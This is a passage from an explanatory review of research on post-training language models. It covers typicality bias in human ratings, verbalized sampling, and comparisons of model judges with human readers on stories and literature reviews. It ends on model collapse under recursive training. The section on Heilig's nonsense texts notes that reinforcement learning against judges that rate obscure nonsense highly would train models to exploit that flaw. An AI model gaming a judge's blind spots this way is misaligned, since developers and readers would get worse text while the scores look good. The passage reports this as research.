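where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the reward turns the α term into π<sub>ref</sub> raised to the power α/β, because the exponential undoes the logarithm. The noise cancels, since it is the same for every answer, and this leaves

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

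So any positive bias raises the original probabilities to a power above 1. Suppose a model chooses between two equally good wordings 60% and 40% of the time, and α is twice β, so the power is 3. The quality term is the same for both and drops out. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.216 and 0.064, and dividing each by their sum, 0.280, gives about 77% and 23%. The raters' mild preference for familiar wording has made the model favor the more common option much more strongly, with no gain in quality.

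*Verbalized Sampling* measures the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and helpfulness separately. The answers in each pair respond to the same prompt and have equal correctness ratings. The researchers used two base models to score how predictable each answer was, and estimated α at 0.57 with one and 0.65 with the other. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in predictability was one standard deviation above average than when it was one standard deviation below.

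That is a large effect, but equally correct answers can differ in quality. A well-organised answer may be both more predictable and more helpful, and the estimate would count that as bias. The measured α also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because it applies to the average log-probability *per token*, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 200 tokens, the equivalent α would be 200 times smaller, so the power of 3 is only an illustration.

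Typicality bias explains why answers become more alike, but it does not easily explain "delve". If a base model writes "explores" 95% of the time and "delves" 5%, raising those probabilities to the power of 3 and rescaling them reduces "delves" to about 0.015%. The bias could make "delves" more common only where the base model already favoured it, perhaps in the first sentence of a formal abstract. A word can be likely in one context and rare overall. In Parikh's census, the answer the models gave most often was the most common word among the candidates in only 14 of 96 categories, yet the base models he tested already ranked that answer first in 56% to 68% of the categories.

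Otherwise raters must have liked the word itself, or something that came with it. The same mathematics shows how training can amplify a slight preference. In the standard model of paired choices, a 52.4% to 47.6% split corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.096. With β at 0.1, an illustrative value, training would multiply the odds of the preferred text by about 2.6. This supports Juzek and Ward's idea that a preference too small to notice can visibly change a model's vocabulary, but a 2.6-fold increase is far smaller than the 84-fold increase in "nuanced".

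### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* is to change the prompt. If someone asks for a joke about coffee five times, a model may tell the same joke five times. The researchers instead ask for five jokes and the probability of each. They reason that post-training pushes the model towards the most typical response to any request, and that the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set.

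*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports part of this. Models asked to choose evenly among several options returned the same one in more than 94% of calls, even though they could describe the distribution correctly.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ten or so models, using a diversity score that rises as the answers become less similar in meaning:

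| Task | One answer per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

By the automatic score, most of the gain comes from asking for five answers at once. Human ratings of poems and stories did not show this pattern. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4, stories scored 2.74 with single requests, 2.76 with a plain list and 3.06 with probabilities. For jokes, the human ratings also showed that most of the gain came from the plain list.

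The evidence on quality is weaker because the judge was another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored the poems about as highly as poems from ordinary prompts. Smaller models sometimes wrote worse when they had to produce several answers and estimate their probabilities. Asking for something unusual is no substitute for this method. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", 44% of the answers were durian.

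The method may be more useful for making training data than for conversation. *Verbalized Sampling* had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each kind of prompt, had another model solve them, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the results. Qwen's average score on three benchmarks was 27.2% before fine-tuning. It was 26.1% after fine-tuning on questions from single requests, 30.5% with plain lists and 32.7% with verbalized sampling. A program can check the answers to those benchmarks. The researchers also measured how varied the poems, stories and jokes were, but they did not count over-used words.

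## Model judges compared with human readers

A language model can score as many essays as a training run needs, but it is hard to know whether its scores mean the same thing as a good reader's. Researchers have checked this by giving the same short stories, literature reviews and stylistic exercises to models and to people. Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, used nonsense texts instead.

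### Nonsense with high scores

Heilig started with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street, it rains, and he sees a surveillance camera. He altered them step by step, adding words from categories such as bodily references, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10. The most extreme versions, including one that began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash", meant almost nothing. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* reports that the models consistently gave nonsense the higher scores, even with their reasoning features turned on.

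Heilig published a first experiment of this kind in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5. By March 2026 he had repeated the test on every version up to GPT-5.4. In between, he noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment", and he suspects that someone at OpenAI had taught the model to recognise them. Even if he is right, GPT-5.4 still rated this sort of text highly. Adding nonsense to arguments also changed the models' ratings of them, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse.

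Reinforcement learning with such a judge would train the model to write nonsense. Heilig warns that effects like this could pass from one model version to the next as companies use models to judge other models' work.

Henry Shevlin, associate director of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, doubts that human readers are so different from model judges. He expects almost any form of intelligence to have blind spots. Obscure prose has certainly impressed human readers before, but testing whether they share this weakness would require people to score the same sentences. Even if they do share it, training exploits it much more thoroughly, because a model in training submits millions of answers and is adjusted after each batch, whereas a human writer who discovers that a reviewer likes obscure prose can submit only a few more manuscripts. Shevlin says the effect leaves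 work with little human oversight "ripe for exploitation", and gives the example of journals that use models to review submissions.

### Human text against generated text

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used ordinary stories, which are a fairer test than nonsense. It collected 100 stories that Reddit users had written in response to prompts and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One model judge, Llama-3.3-70B, and 115 people, from professors to readers with no university education, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 aspects of creativity without being told who had written them. The judge rated each aspect in a separate request so that one score could not influence the next.

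| Average score | People: human stories | People: generated stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: generated stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |

People rated the two groups of stories similarly. The only statistically significant differences were in authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail), where the generated stories scored higher. The model judge scored the generated stories higher on all 11 aspects, and on six of them it gave every generated story a perfect 5.

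A judge that gives every essay a perfect score is useless as a source of reward, because the model learns only from differences between scores. A developer could have the judge score on a finer scale or choose between two essays, but would then need some reason to trust the finer distinctions.

The judge's scores for the human stories varied more, so Tutone and colleagues could compare its ranking of them with the readers' ranking. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. These figures probably understate the judge's ability, because each story had only about two human ratings, and even an excellent judge could not closely match such noisy averages. Most of the readers were native Italian speakers, and they could choose to read the stories in Italian, with the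 human stories translated by Gemini 3 Pro. Some of them may therefore have been comparing one model's wording with another's.

Experts and model judges disagreed far more about scientific writing. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 researchers with experience of writing AI papers and matched them to topics in their own areas. The experts saw two anonymous drafts of a literature review side by side and answered five questions, including which draft they would rather use as a starting point. They made about 3,000 comparisons. Of the 904 comparisons between a human draft and a machine draft that had a winner, the machine draft won 208, or 23%.

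The researchers then had a model, Qwen3-235B, judge 500 of the same comparisons, and converted both sets of verdicts into Elo ratings. In this system, which comes from chess, the gap between two ratings gives the odds that one side beats the other, and on the usual scale 400 points means odds of ten to one. These are some of the ratings for overall usefulness:

| Drafts by | Experts' rating | Model judge's rating |
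|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1,669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,449 | 2,490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1,286 | 2,096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,136 | 1,068 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

A human draft should beat one by GPT-5.2 almost four times in five according to the experts' ratings, but practically never according to the judge's.

The experts had quite similar tastes, so taste doesn't easily explain why the judge disagreed with them. Pairs of experts agreed on overall usefulness 86% of the time, while the judge agreed with the experts 61% of the time and with another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, 75% of the time. On whether the citations supported the claims, the two models agreed with each other 75% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other only 56% of the time. Developers sometimes use several judges to cancel out individual errors, but this works only if the judges make different errors.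 Because judges may share errors, high agreement among them is very weak evidence that they are right.

Model judges do not favour generated text in every task. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used 30 exercises, in English translation, from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each exercise, and judges chose which version matched the named style better. Thirteen model judges chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time, and human participants chose it 55.3% of the time. The model judges' result differs from those of the other studies, possibly because a style such as "Cockney" or "sonnet" gives a judge something more definite to look for than "creativity" does.

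The model judges were no longer even-handed once Haverals and Martin added author labels. With correct labels, the judges chose GPT-4's version 29.8% of the time. With the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's text appeared under Queneau's name, they chose it 64.1% of the time. The swap shifted the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7. A developer can easily leave the labels off, but the passages were the same in both conditions, so a large part of the judges' verdict depended on something other than the writing.

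### Choosing between generated texts

In reinforcement learning, a judge rarely has to compare human text with generated text. All sixteen answers come from one model, so a general bias toward generated prose raises all their scores together and cancels out when the formula subtracts the mean. The judge's usefulness depends on whether it can pick the better of two generated texts.

On literature reviews, the model judge agreed with experts about AI drafts more closely than the overall correlation suggests. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.467 between the experts' and the judge's ratings of overall usefulness (their published ratings give about 0.64), but nearly all of the disagreement concerns the human drafts. Without those, the experts and the judge ranked the nine AI systems in the same order except for two swapped pairs of neighbours. However, the systems differed greatly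 in ability, and telling GPT-5.2's drafts from Gemini 2.5 Pro's is much easier than ranking sixteen drafts by GPT-5.2.

WritingPreferenceBench, introduced in *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026), is a harder test. The researchers had 20 models write responses in 51 categories, from product manuals to poetry, and used an automatic filter to remove responses with serious errors. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese. The lengths were matched fairly loosely, since they varied about three times as much among the preferred English texts as among the rejected ones.

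Fourteen model judges agreed with the annotators on an average of 53.9% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Four conventional reward models, which output a score without explaining it, averaged 52.7%. The 52.7% figure may contain an error, because two of the four models have identical published scores in seven of the eight English genres.

The judges differed more than their average suggests. A judge guessing at random on 1,200 pairs would rarely score more than three points away from 50%. Doubao-1.5-Pro reached 68.7% in English and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, so both were clearly detecting something that the annotators valued. (ByteDance makes Doubao, and its researchers helped to build the benchmark.) OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%, which is within the range expected from guessing. More reasoning ability did not by itself help in this group, though these models are from 2025 and current ones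 may do better.

The best result came from RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a small reward model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses. It agreed with the annotators on 81.8% of the English pairs and 73.3% of the Chinese ones. Another reward model of the same type and size, built on a different version of Qwen, agreed on only 56.8% and 50.3%. Something else about the successful model, perhaps its training data, must account for much of the difference, which casts doubt on Ying and colleagues' conclusion that judging subjective quality may require this kind of intermediate reasoning.

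Agreement with the annotators also varied widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them on 80% of the English poems but only 35% of the scripts, and 13 of the 14 judges fell below 50% on scripts. A judge that does worse than guessing is more harmful than one that guesses, because training on its choices would push a model towards the scripts that the annotators liked less. However, the published percentages suggest that there were only about 23 pairs of English scripts. All the judges saw the same pairs, so a few unusual ones could have misled them all.

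Examples of expert judgments can improve a judge without further training. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B a few earlier comparisons on similar topics or with a similar structure, together with the experts' verdicts, and a list of open research questions taken from human drafts. The judge's correlation with experts on overall usefulness rose from 0.467 to 0.792. Random examples helped less. Since most of the original disagreement was about human drafts, part of the gain could come from showing the judge what human drafts look like. Separate correlations for the nine AI systems would show whether it did, and would also give better evidence of the judge's value in training.

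### Whose judgment should count

Human readers disagree with one another in systematic ways. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that trained writers preferred human excerpts, while general readers preferred the chatbots'. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas found the same split, and the model judges agreed with the general readers.

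They asked 60 people and 60 models to write stories of about five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two psychology graduate students with experience of creative writing served as the experts. The other raters were 96 members of the public and three models (Claude, Gemini and GPT-4). The table gives the average creativity scores on a five-point scale, followed by how strongly two features of a story predicted its score:

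| | Experts | General readers | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories | 3.58 | 2.45 | 2.41 |
| Generated stories | 2.33 | 3.65 | 4.26 |
| Effect of differing from the other stories | +0.56 | −0.32 | −0.58 |
| Effect of using more distinct words | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.42 |

The experts favored stories that were unlike the rest, while the general readers and the models favored a large vocabulary. However, the last two rows partly repeat the first two, because generated stories were longer and more alike. Anyone who preferred generated stories, for whatever reason, would show the same pattern.

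The experts may also have given some stories lower scores because they believed a machine had written them. They correctly identified the author as a person or a machine 94% of the time, and Haverals and Martin's labels show that a belief about authorship can change a verdict. But the general readers were right 81% of the time and still gave the generated stories higher scores, so recognising machine writing doesn't necessarily make people dislike it.

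The amount each group read may matter more. Each expert read all 431 stories, while the general readers supplied five ratings for each of 273 stories, or about 14 stories per person. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the generated stories, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human ones. Someone who reads 14 stories might see the phrase once or twice and find it pleasant, but someone who reads all 431 would probably tire of it.

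There is a reasonable case for using general readers' preferences. Most people who use a chatbot are not writers, and it seems high-handed to train one on the tastes of two graduate students when its users prefer something else. This conflict arises for stories and everyday prose but hardly at all for literature reviews, because their users are the experts.

A first impression is a poor guide to what users will want after a year. People who use a chatbot every day read far more than 14 of its answers, so they are closer to the experts' position than to that of a rater hired for an afternoon. Trial users liked the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew, but expert testers did not. Experienced readers who see many outputs from the same model are probably the better standard for training, and ordinary users could check whether the experts have developed preferences that others don't share.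 A model judge that scores each story separately is even more limited than a general reader, because it scores each one without access to the other 430.

### Familiar text and related models

A judge's relationship to the writer can also affect its verdict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) brings together three earlier findings. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that model judges prefer their own writing, a bias known as self-preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) offered a simpler explanation, that judges give low-perplexity text, which they find easy to predict, higher scores than people do, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually easy for it to predict because it chose tokens it considered likely. Li and others (2025) found that judges also favour models related to them through shared training data or a common ancestor.

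Predictability could explain all three findings, since related models tend to predict each other's text well. If judges favour only their own text, a developer can avoid the bias by using another company's model as the judge. That model will have much the same bias, though, if judges favour predictable text in general.

Self-preference in the narrow sense does not explain the literature review results, because Qwen3-235B ranked its own drafts well below those of GPT-5.2. The stories fit the predictability account better. Tutone and colleagues measured each story's perplexity, or how unpredictable its text was to their judge, and found that the judge's scores tended to fall as perplexity rose on all 11 aspects. These included originality and surprise, where any effect of perplexity should have been to raise scores. But some predictable stories are easier to follow, and human readers also leaned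 slightly towards predictable stories, with a rank correlation of −0.23 between perplexity and effectiveness.

### A judge followed through its training

These biases would be much more serious if training strengthened them. Post-training makes a model's writing more predictable, partly because of human raters' typicality bias. If it also made the model score predictable writing more highly, the model would be a bad judge for its successors, because it would mark down any that wrote less predictably.

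Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of open models with 7 billion parameters. OLMo-2 has public versions from four stages of training: the base model and the models produced by SFT, then DPO, then a final round of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Zephyr has three versions, which are its Mistral base model and the models produced by SFT and then DPO. Each of the seven versions wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made.

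To measure how predictable a story was, they gave it to another model (the reader) and averaged the surprise over its *N* tokens:

$$s = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A token that the reader considered certain adds nothing, and an unlikely token adds a lot. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *s*. Including the prompt mattered because, without it, the opening words of any story look surprising. A one-word story, "Silence", scored as extremely unpredictable only because it was short.

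The base model of the other family scored how surprising each model's stories were. After training, surprise fell by 7.0% to 9.2% for OLMo-2's stories and by 24% to 25% for Zephyr's. SFT lowered the average for Zephyr from 2.105 to 1.581. In terms of perplexity, the scoring model's uncertainty fell from the equivalent of choosing among about eight equally likely tokens to choosing among about five.

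Almost all of the drop came with SFT, and DPO added nothing to it. But the stories kept becoming more predictable to each family's own trained model through DPO as well. Preference training seems to have moved the writing towards a style specific to the family without making it easier for an outside model to predict. This complicates the claim that preference training alone makes models write alike.

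The same seven versions then acted as judges. Each compared 200 pairs of stories by the other family, so none judged its own family's work. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers showed each judge both stories, began a sentence about which response was better, and read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They averaged the results over both orders of presentation. For each judge they then fitted

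$$p_x = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\ln \ell_x - \ln \ell_y)$$

Here *p*<sub>x</sub> is the probability that the judge picks story *x* over story *y*, *s* is each story's surprise and ℓ is its length. A negative *b* means the judge favours the more predictable story when length is held constant. If training strengthened that preference, *b* would become more negative from one stage to the next.

The models' preference for predictable stories barely changed during training. For OLMo-2, *b* was −0.057 in the base model and −0.069 at the end of training. The two stories in a pair differed in surprise by 0.40 on average, and that difference made the base model about 2.3 percentage points more likely to pick the more predictable story, and the final model about 2.8 points more likely. For Zephyr, *b* rose from +0.024 to +0.076, a move away from predictable text.

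Because the experiment used only ten prompts, Nik Khah and Bahreini also estimated how large a change it could have missed. They drew ten prompts at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and refitted the base judge and the trained judge on the same draw. They did this 5,000 times. In the worst case, OLMo-2's final judge, the preference for predictable text grew by less than 2.7 percentage points in 95% of the draws for an average pair, and by less than about 5 points for pairs with an unusually large difference in surprise. OLMo-2's small preference could therefore have doubled without the study detecting it. The researchers added this calculation after seeing the results, and they warn that it may be optimistic with so few prompts.

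A shift of 2.7 points could still matter, since training can amplify a preference as small as the one Juzek and Ward found among their raters. The study shows that training did not give these judges a strong new preference for predictable text, though it may have given them a weak one.

### Stories with their words scrambled

A model that cannot judge stories still assigns probabilities to "A" and "B", but its value of *b* would be meaningless. So before measuring taste, the researchers gave each judge 60 pairs, each containing an intact story and the same words in random order. To pass, a judge had to prefer the intact story in at least 80% of the pairs.

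| Judge | Chose the intact story as "better" | Chose it as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 after SFT | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr after SFT | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr after DPO | 98% | 40% |

Every judge passed when asked which story was better. When asked which was more creative, both base models passed and all five trained models failed. OLMo-2's trained versions mostly answered "A" whichever story came first. Zephyr after SFT instead confidently picked the scrambled words 87% of the time.

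Changing the format of the prompt made no difference, but changing "creative" to "better" fixed the problem. Nik Khah and Bahreini think that Zephyr was treating "creative" as "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. Heilig saw something similar in much larger models, although he asked about literary quality and used sentences that had some grammar. The failure may be limited to extreme cases, since the same judges gave varied and sometimes sensible answers about real stories. Still, shuffling the words of a few dozen stories takes very little work, and it exposes a fault that would not be apparent from a judge's ordinary-looking scores.

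In a second check, all the judges had to choose between a story that answered the prompt and one written for a different prompt, and they picked the right one only 50% to 70% of the time. Training also made the judges more sensitive to length when they were asked about creativity, and by the end of training both families depended more on the order of the stories. A developer can correct for both biases by comparing texts of similar length and showing each pair in both orders.

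### Predictable stories and good stories

The analysis of the main experiment could not separate a preference for predictable stories from a preference for other qualities of late-stage stories. Each pair combined stories from two different stages of training, and later stages produce more predictable text. When Nik Khah and Bahreini controlled for the stage, the estimates for OLMo-2's trained judges changed sign, so they make no claim about whether the trained judges prefer or dislike predictable text.

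A cleaner test needs pairs of stories by the same writer at the same stage that are equally good but differ in predictability. The researchers tried three ways to get such pairs from Zephyr. Asking for an improbable story did not work, because the results were no less predictable than usual. They tended to be about apocalypses and last calls, which may be what a model expects from a story. Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, made the stories less predictable but also damaged them. In one, a river "hasn't existed for centuries" yet appears on a map. The third way was to choose the least predictable of Zephyr's ordinary stories, but some of these also contradicted themselves.

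The two researchers read eight of these pairs without knowing which story was which, and in six they thought the more predictable story was better. They did not run the judges on these pairs, because agreement would only have shown that a judge could detect a broken story. The readers' preference for predictable stories also weakens some of the evidence against judges generally. A judge's preference for low perplexity is a bias only to the extent that it is stronger than good readers' preference, and few studies have measured both preferences on the same texts.

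It is unclear how far these results apply to the judges that companies use now. The two model families date from 2023 and 2024, and their models are at most a tenth the size of Tutone and colleagues' judge. Larger models have gone through much more post-training, including reinforcement learning against judges, which neither family had. No judge in the experiment read its own family's stories, so the experiment did not test self-preference. It also measured how preferences changed during post-training, so it would not count a preference for predictable text acquired in pretraining, though Zephyr's base model showed no sign of one. Using human stories would avoid the problem of broken text, since good writers are often unpredictable but still coherent. A much stronger test would have practised readers rate a few hundred human stories, and then have a large open model judge them at every stage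 of its training.

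## Repeated training on a model's own text, with and without the human originals

Raters, reward models and model judges can pass a bias on to the next model through the text they choose, but generated text can change a model even when nothing selects it. If each model in a series trains on whatever the previous one wrote, rare words, facts and constructions tend to disappear, and errors that no person made start to appear. Researchers call this model collapse, though they disagree about what the term covers.

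### How a rare item disappears

Suppose people begin 1% of their letters with "Salutations". A model learns this rate correctly and writes 100 letters, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of the 100 begins with "Salutations" is

$$(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If the second model copies the rates it sees, it will then never write the word, and no later model can learn it. If the word survives, its rate may have changed. For example, two letters containing it out of 100 would make the rate 2%. After two rounds, the chance that the word has disappeared is about 53%.

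On average, the rate drifts neither up nor down, but it can recover from a low value and not from zero, so eventually every letter begins the same way. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the Nature paper that made the problem widely known, shows that an item's chance of being the only one left equals its original probability. "Salutations" therefore has a 1% chance of becoming the only opening and a 99% chance of disappearing.

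Larger samples protect this word. In 1,000 letters, it would be missing about once in 23,000 tries, but an opening that people use 0.1% of the time would now be missing 37% of the time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the number of generations before a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text. Total uniformity takes far longer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that the expected time is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original text. With the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public human text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But even very large collections contain many words that occur only once or twice, and these could disappear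 within a few generations.

All of this is sampling error, which would vanish if each model wrote an infinite amount of text. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish it from two errors of fitting. First, a model may be too simple to match its data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to two separate clusters puts much of its probability in the empty space between them. Second, training may fail to find the best fit the model could achieve.

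Fitting errors make real language models behave differently from the letter example. A neural network almost never gives a word a probability of exactly zero, so a lost word can occasionally come back. For the same reason, it can produce combinations of words that nobody wrote, and the next model will learn those too.

### The Nature experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the model on the articles, cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations became the training text for the next model. They repeated this for nine generations, in five separate runs.

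The model's perplexity on real articles was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the human text. The later generations, which trained only on generated text, lost "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This must mean that perplexity rose by that much, because the published plot of these runs has a scale from 35 to 60. In a second set of runs, every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles. Those runs fit on a scale from 32 to 42, so keeping a tenth of the human text seems to have prevented more than half of the increase. However, the second set also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, which may account for some of the difference.

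Over successive generations, the models produced more and more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with a small amount that it would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about who designed medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled passage on Revival architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

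The experiment's use of beam search exaggerates the loss of rare text. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one, so it discards unlikely wordings by design in every generation, in addition to those that a small sample would lose by chance. The model was also tiny, even by 2024 standards.

### Replacing the original text or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that most earlier experiments threw away the old text after each generation, whereas human writing stays on the web after a company trains a model. They therefore tested both replacing the old text with newly generated text and adding the new text to the old.

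They pretrained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. In one version, the next model trained only on the latest collection, and in the other it trained on the originals and all the generated collections. The table shows the test loss of a model with 9 million parameters, which is its average surprise per token on held-out stories from the original collection.

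| Training text after the first model | First model | Fourth model | Tenth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals plus all generated text | 1.82 | 1.74 | not reported |
| Latest generated text only | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Latest generated text only, in growing amounts | 1.82 | 2.18 | not reported |

Perplexity (*e* raised to the test loss) tripled with replacement, from about 6 to about 18 by the tenth model. It fell slightly with addition, though later models also trained for more steps because they had more text. The last row shows that the amount of text alone does not explain the difference.

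Sampling at a low temperature of 0.3, which discarded most rare text, made replacement much worse. The loss reached 9.85 by the tenth model, a perplexity of about 19,000. Keeping the originals protected the models even at this temperature. The loss at the fourth model was 1.75, almost the same as at the normal temperature.

But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "originals" here are generated text with a deliberately small vocabulary. The experiment shows that keeping them stabilises the average loss, but it can't show how much of the variety of human writing would survive. A parallel experiment with pictures of faces gives some reason for concern. Image models trained with the original photographs retained still produced varied faces, but details such as glasses and accessories largely disappeared.

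### Why the error stays bounded

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved that adding works in a case simple enough to solve exactly. Each model is a linear regression with *d* coefficients. The first fits *T* real data points, whose values follow a true linear rule plus random noise with variance σ². It then generates *T* new values from its fitted rule, with fresh noise, for the next model to fit.

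If new data replace old, an earlier result by Dohmatob and colleagues gives the expected squared error of the *n*th model:

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

Each model fits some of the noise in its training data as if it were part of the rule. The next model is trained on data that follows this distorted rule and adds an independent error of the same size, so after 100 models the expected squared error is 100 times as large as after the first.

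If new data join the old, the error is

$$E_{\text{add}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

When the *i*th model trains, the newest data make up only 1/*i* of the total, so their noise moves the fitted rule 1/*i* as far as it would if the model trained on those data alone, and the squared shift is 1/*i*² as large. Later data are generated from the shifted rule, so they neither undo the shift nor enlarge it.

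The sum of 1/*i*² converges because its terms shrink fast enough. For every *i* from 2 upwards, 1/*i*² is smaller than 1/(*i*−1) − 1/*i*. Adding these differences up to *i* = *n* leaves only 1 − 1/*n*, so the terms after the first add up to less than 1. The total therefore stays below 2, and its limit is π²/6, or about 1.645.

If each model instead trains on a growing amount of data from its immediate predecessor alone, the terms are 1/*i*, and their sum grows without limit, although slowly. In multiples of the first model's error:

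| Number of models | Replace | Replace with growing amounts | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The share of real data falls towards zero in the last column too, reaching 1% after 100 models. The error stays bounded because the early data still constrain the fit, but it never falls below the first model's error.

Adding new letters to the originals has a similar effect in the letter example. Suppose one of the 100 original letters begins with "Salutations" and none of the next 100 does. Its rate in the combined collection is then 0.5% instead of zero, and the third model may well produce it again. But there is a 61% chance that none of the next 100 letters will use it, which would lower its rate to one in 300. So a rare item cannot vanish from the collection, but it can become much rarer.

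### A fixed training budget

Training each model on all the text accumulated so far takes more compute every time. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) studied an alternative in which all the text is kept, but each model trains on a random sample of constant size. By the tenth model, about a tenth of that sample comes from the human originals.

In five settings, including fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 models and pretraining on TinyStories, the test loss was higher than when models trained on all the data but lower than when new data replaced the old. Kazdan and colleagues describe the decline in performance as slow and gradual in their abstract, but write elsewhere that the losses typically level off. Both can be true if the decline slows over time, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody has proved it must stop.

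Kazdan and colleagues also found that adding a little generated text lowered the test loss when real text was scarce, but adding any generated text raised the loss when real text was plentiful.

*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a more pessimistic theoretical result by Dohmatob and others, in which a share of generated data as small as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is consistent with the regression proof, which shows only that the error has an upper limit, not that more data will reduce it.

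### Rapid repetition from a software setting

The theory predicts gradual decline, but in some experiments models repeated the same phrases within ten generations. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) traced one form of this rapid decline to the random numbers the software uses to pick tokens.

The program vLLM, which many researchers use to generate text, draws a random number for every possible token and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. A small number therefore favors a token, so one with a 10% probability and a random number of 0.01 is picked about 91% of the time. This causes no bias if every text gets its own random numbers. But if a researcher sets one seed (the value that determines the random numbers) for a whole batch, every text gets the same numbers at the same positions, and the same tokens are favored in unrelated texts.

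If the researcher also uses that seed in the next generation, the same tokens are lucky again. The model has now trained on text full of them, so they win even more often. Liu and Han separated the two conditions by having StableLM-2-1.6B train on its own text for three generations. They measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique:

| Seed | At the start | After three generations |
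|---|---|---|
| Shared by all texts, repeated every generation | 0.981 | 0.152 |
| Shared by all texts, new every generation | 0.981 | 0.955 |
| Separate for each text, repeated every generation | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Separate for each text, new every generation | 0.999 | 0.999 |

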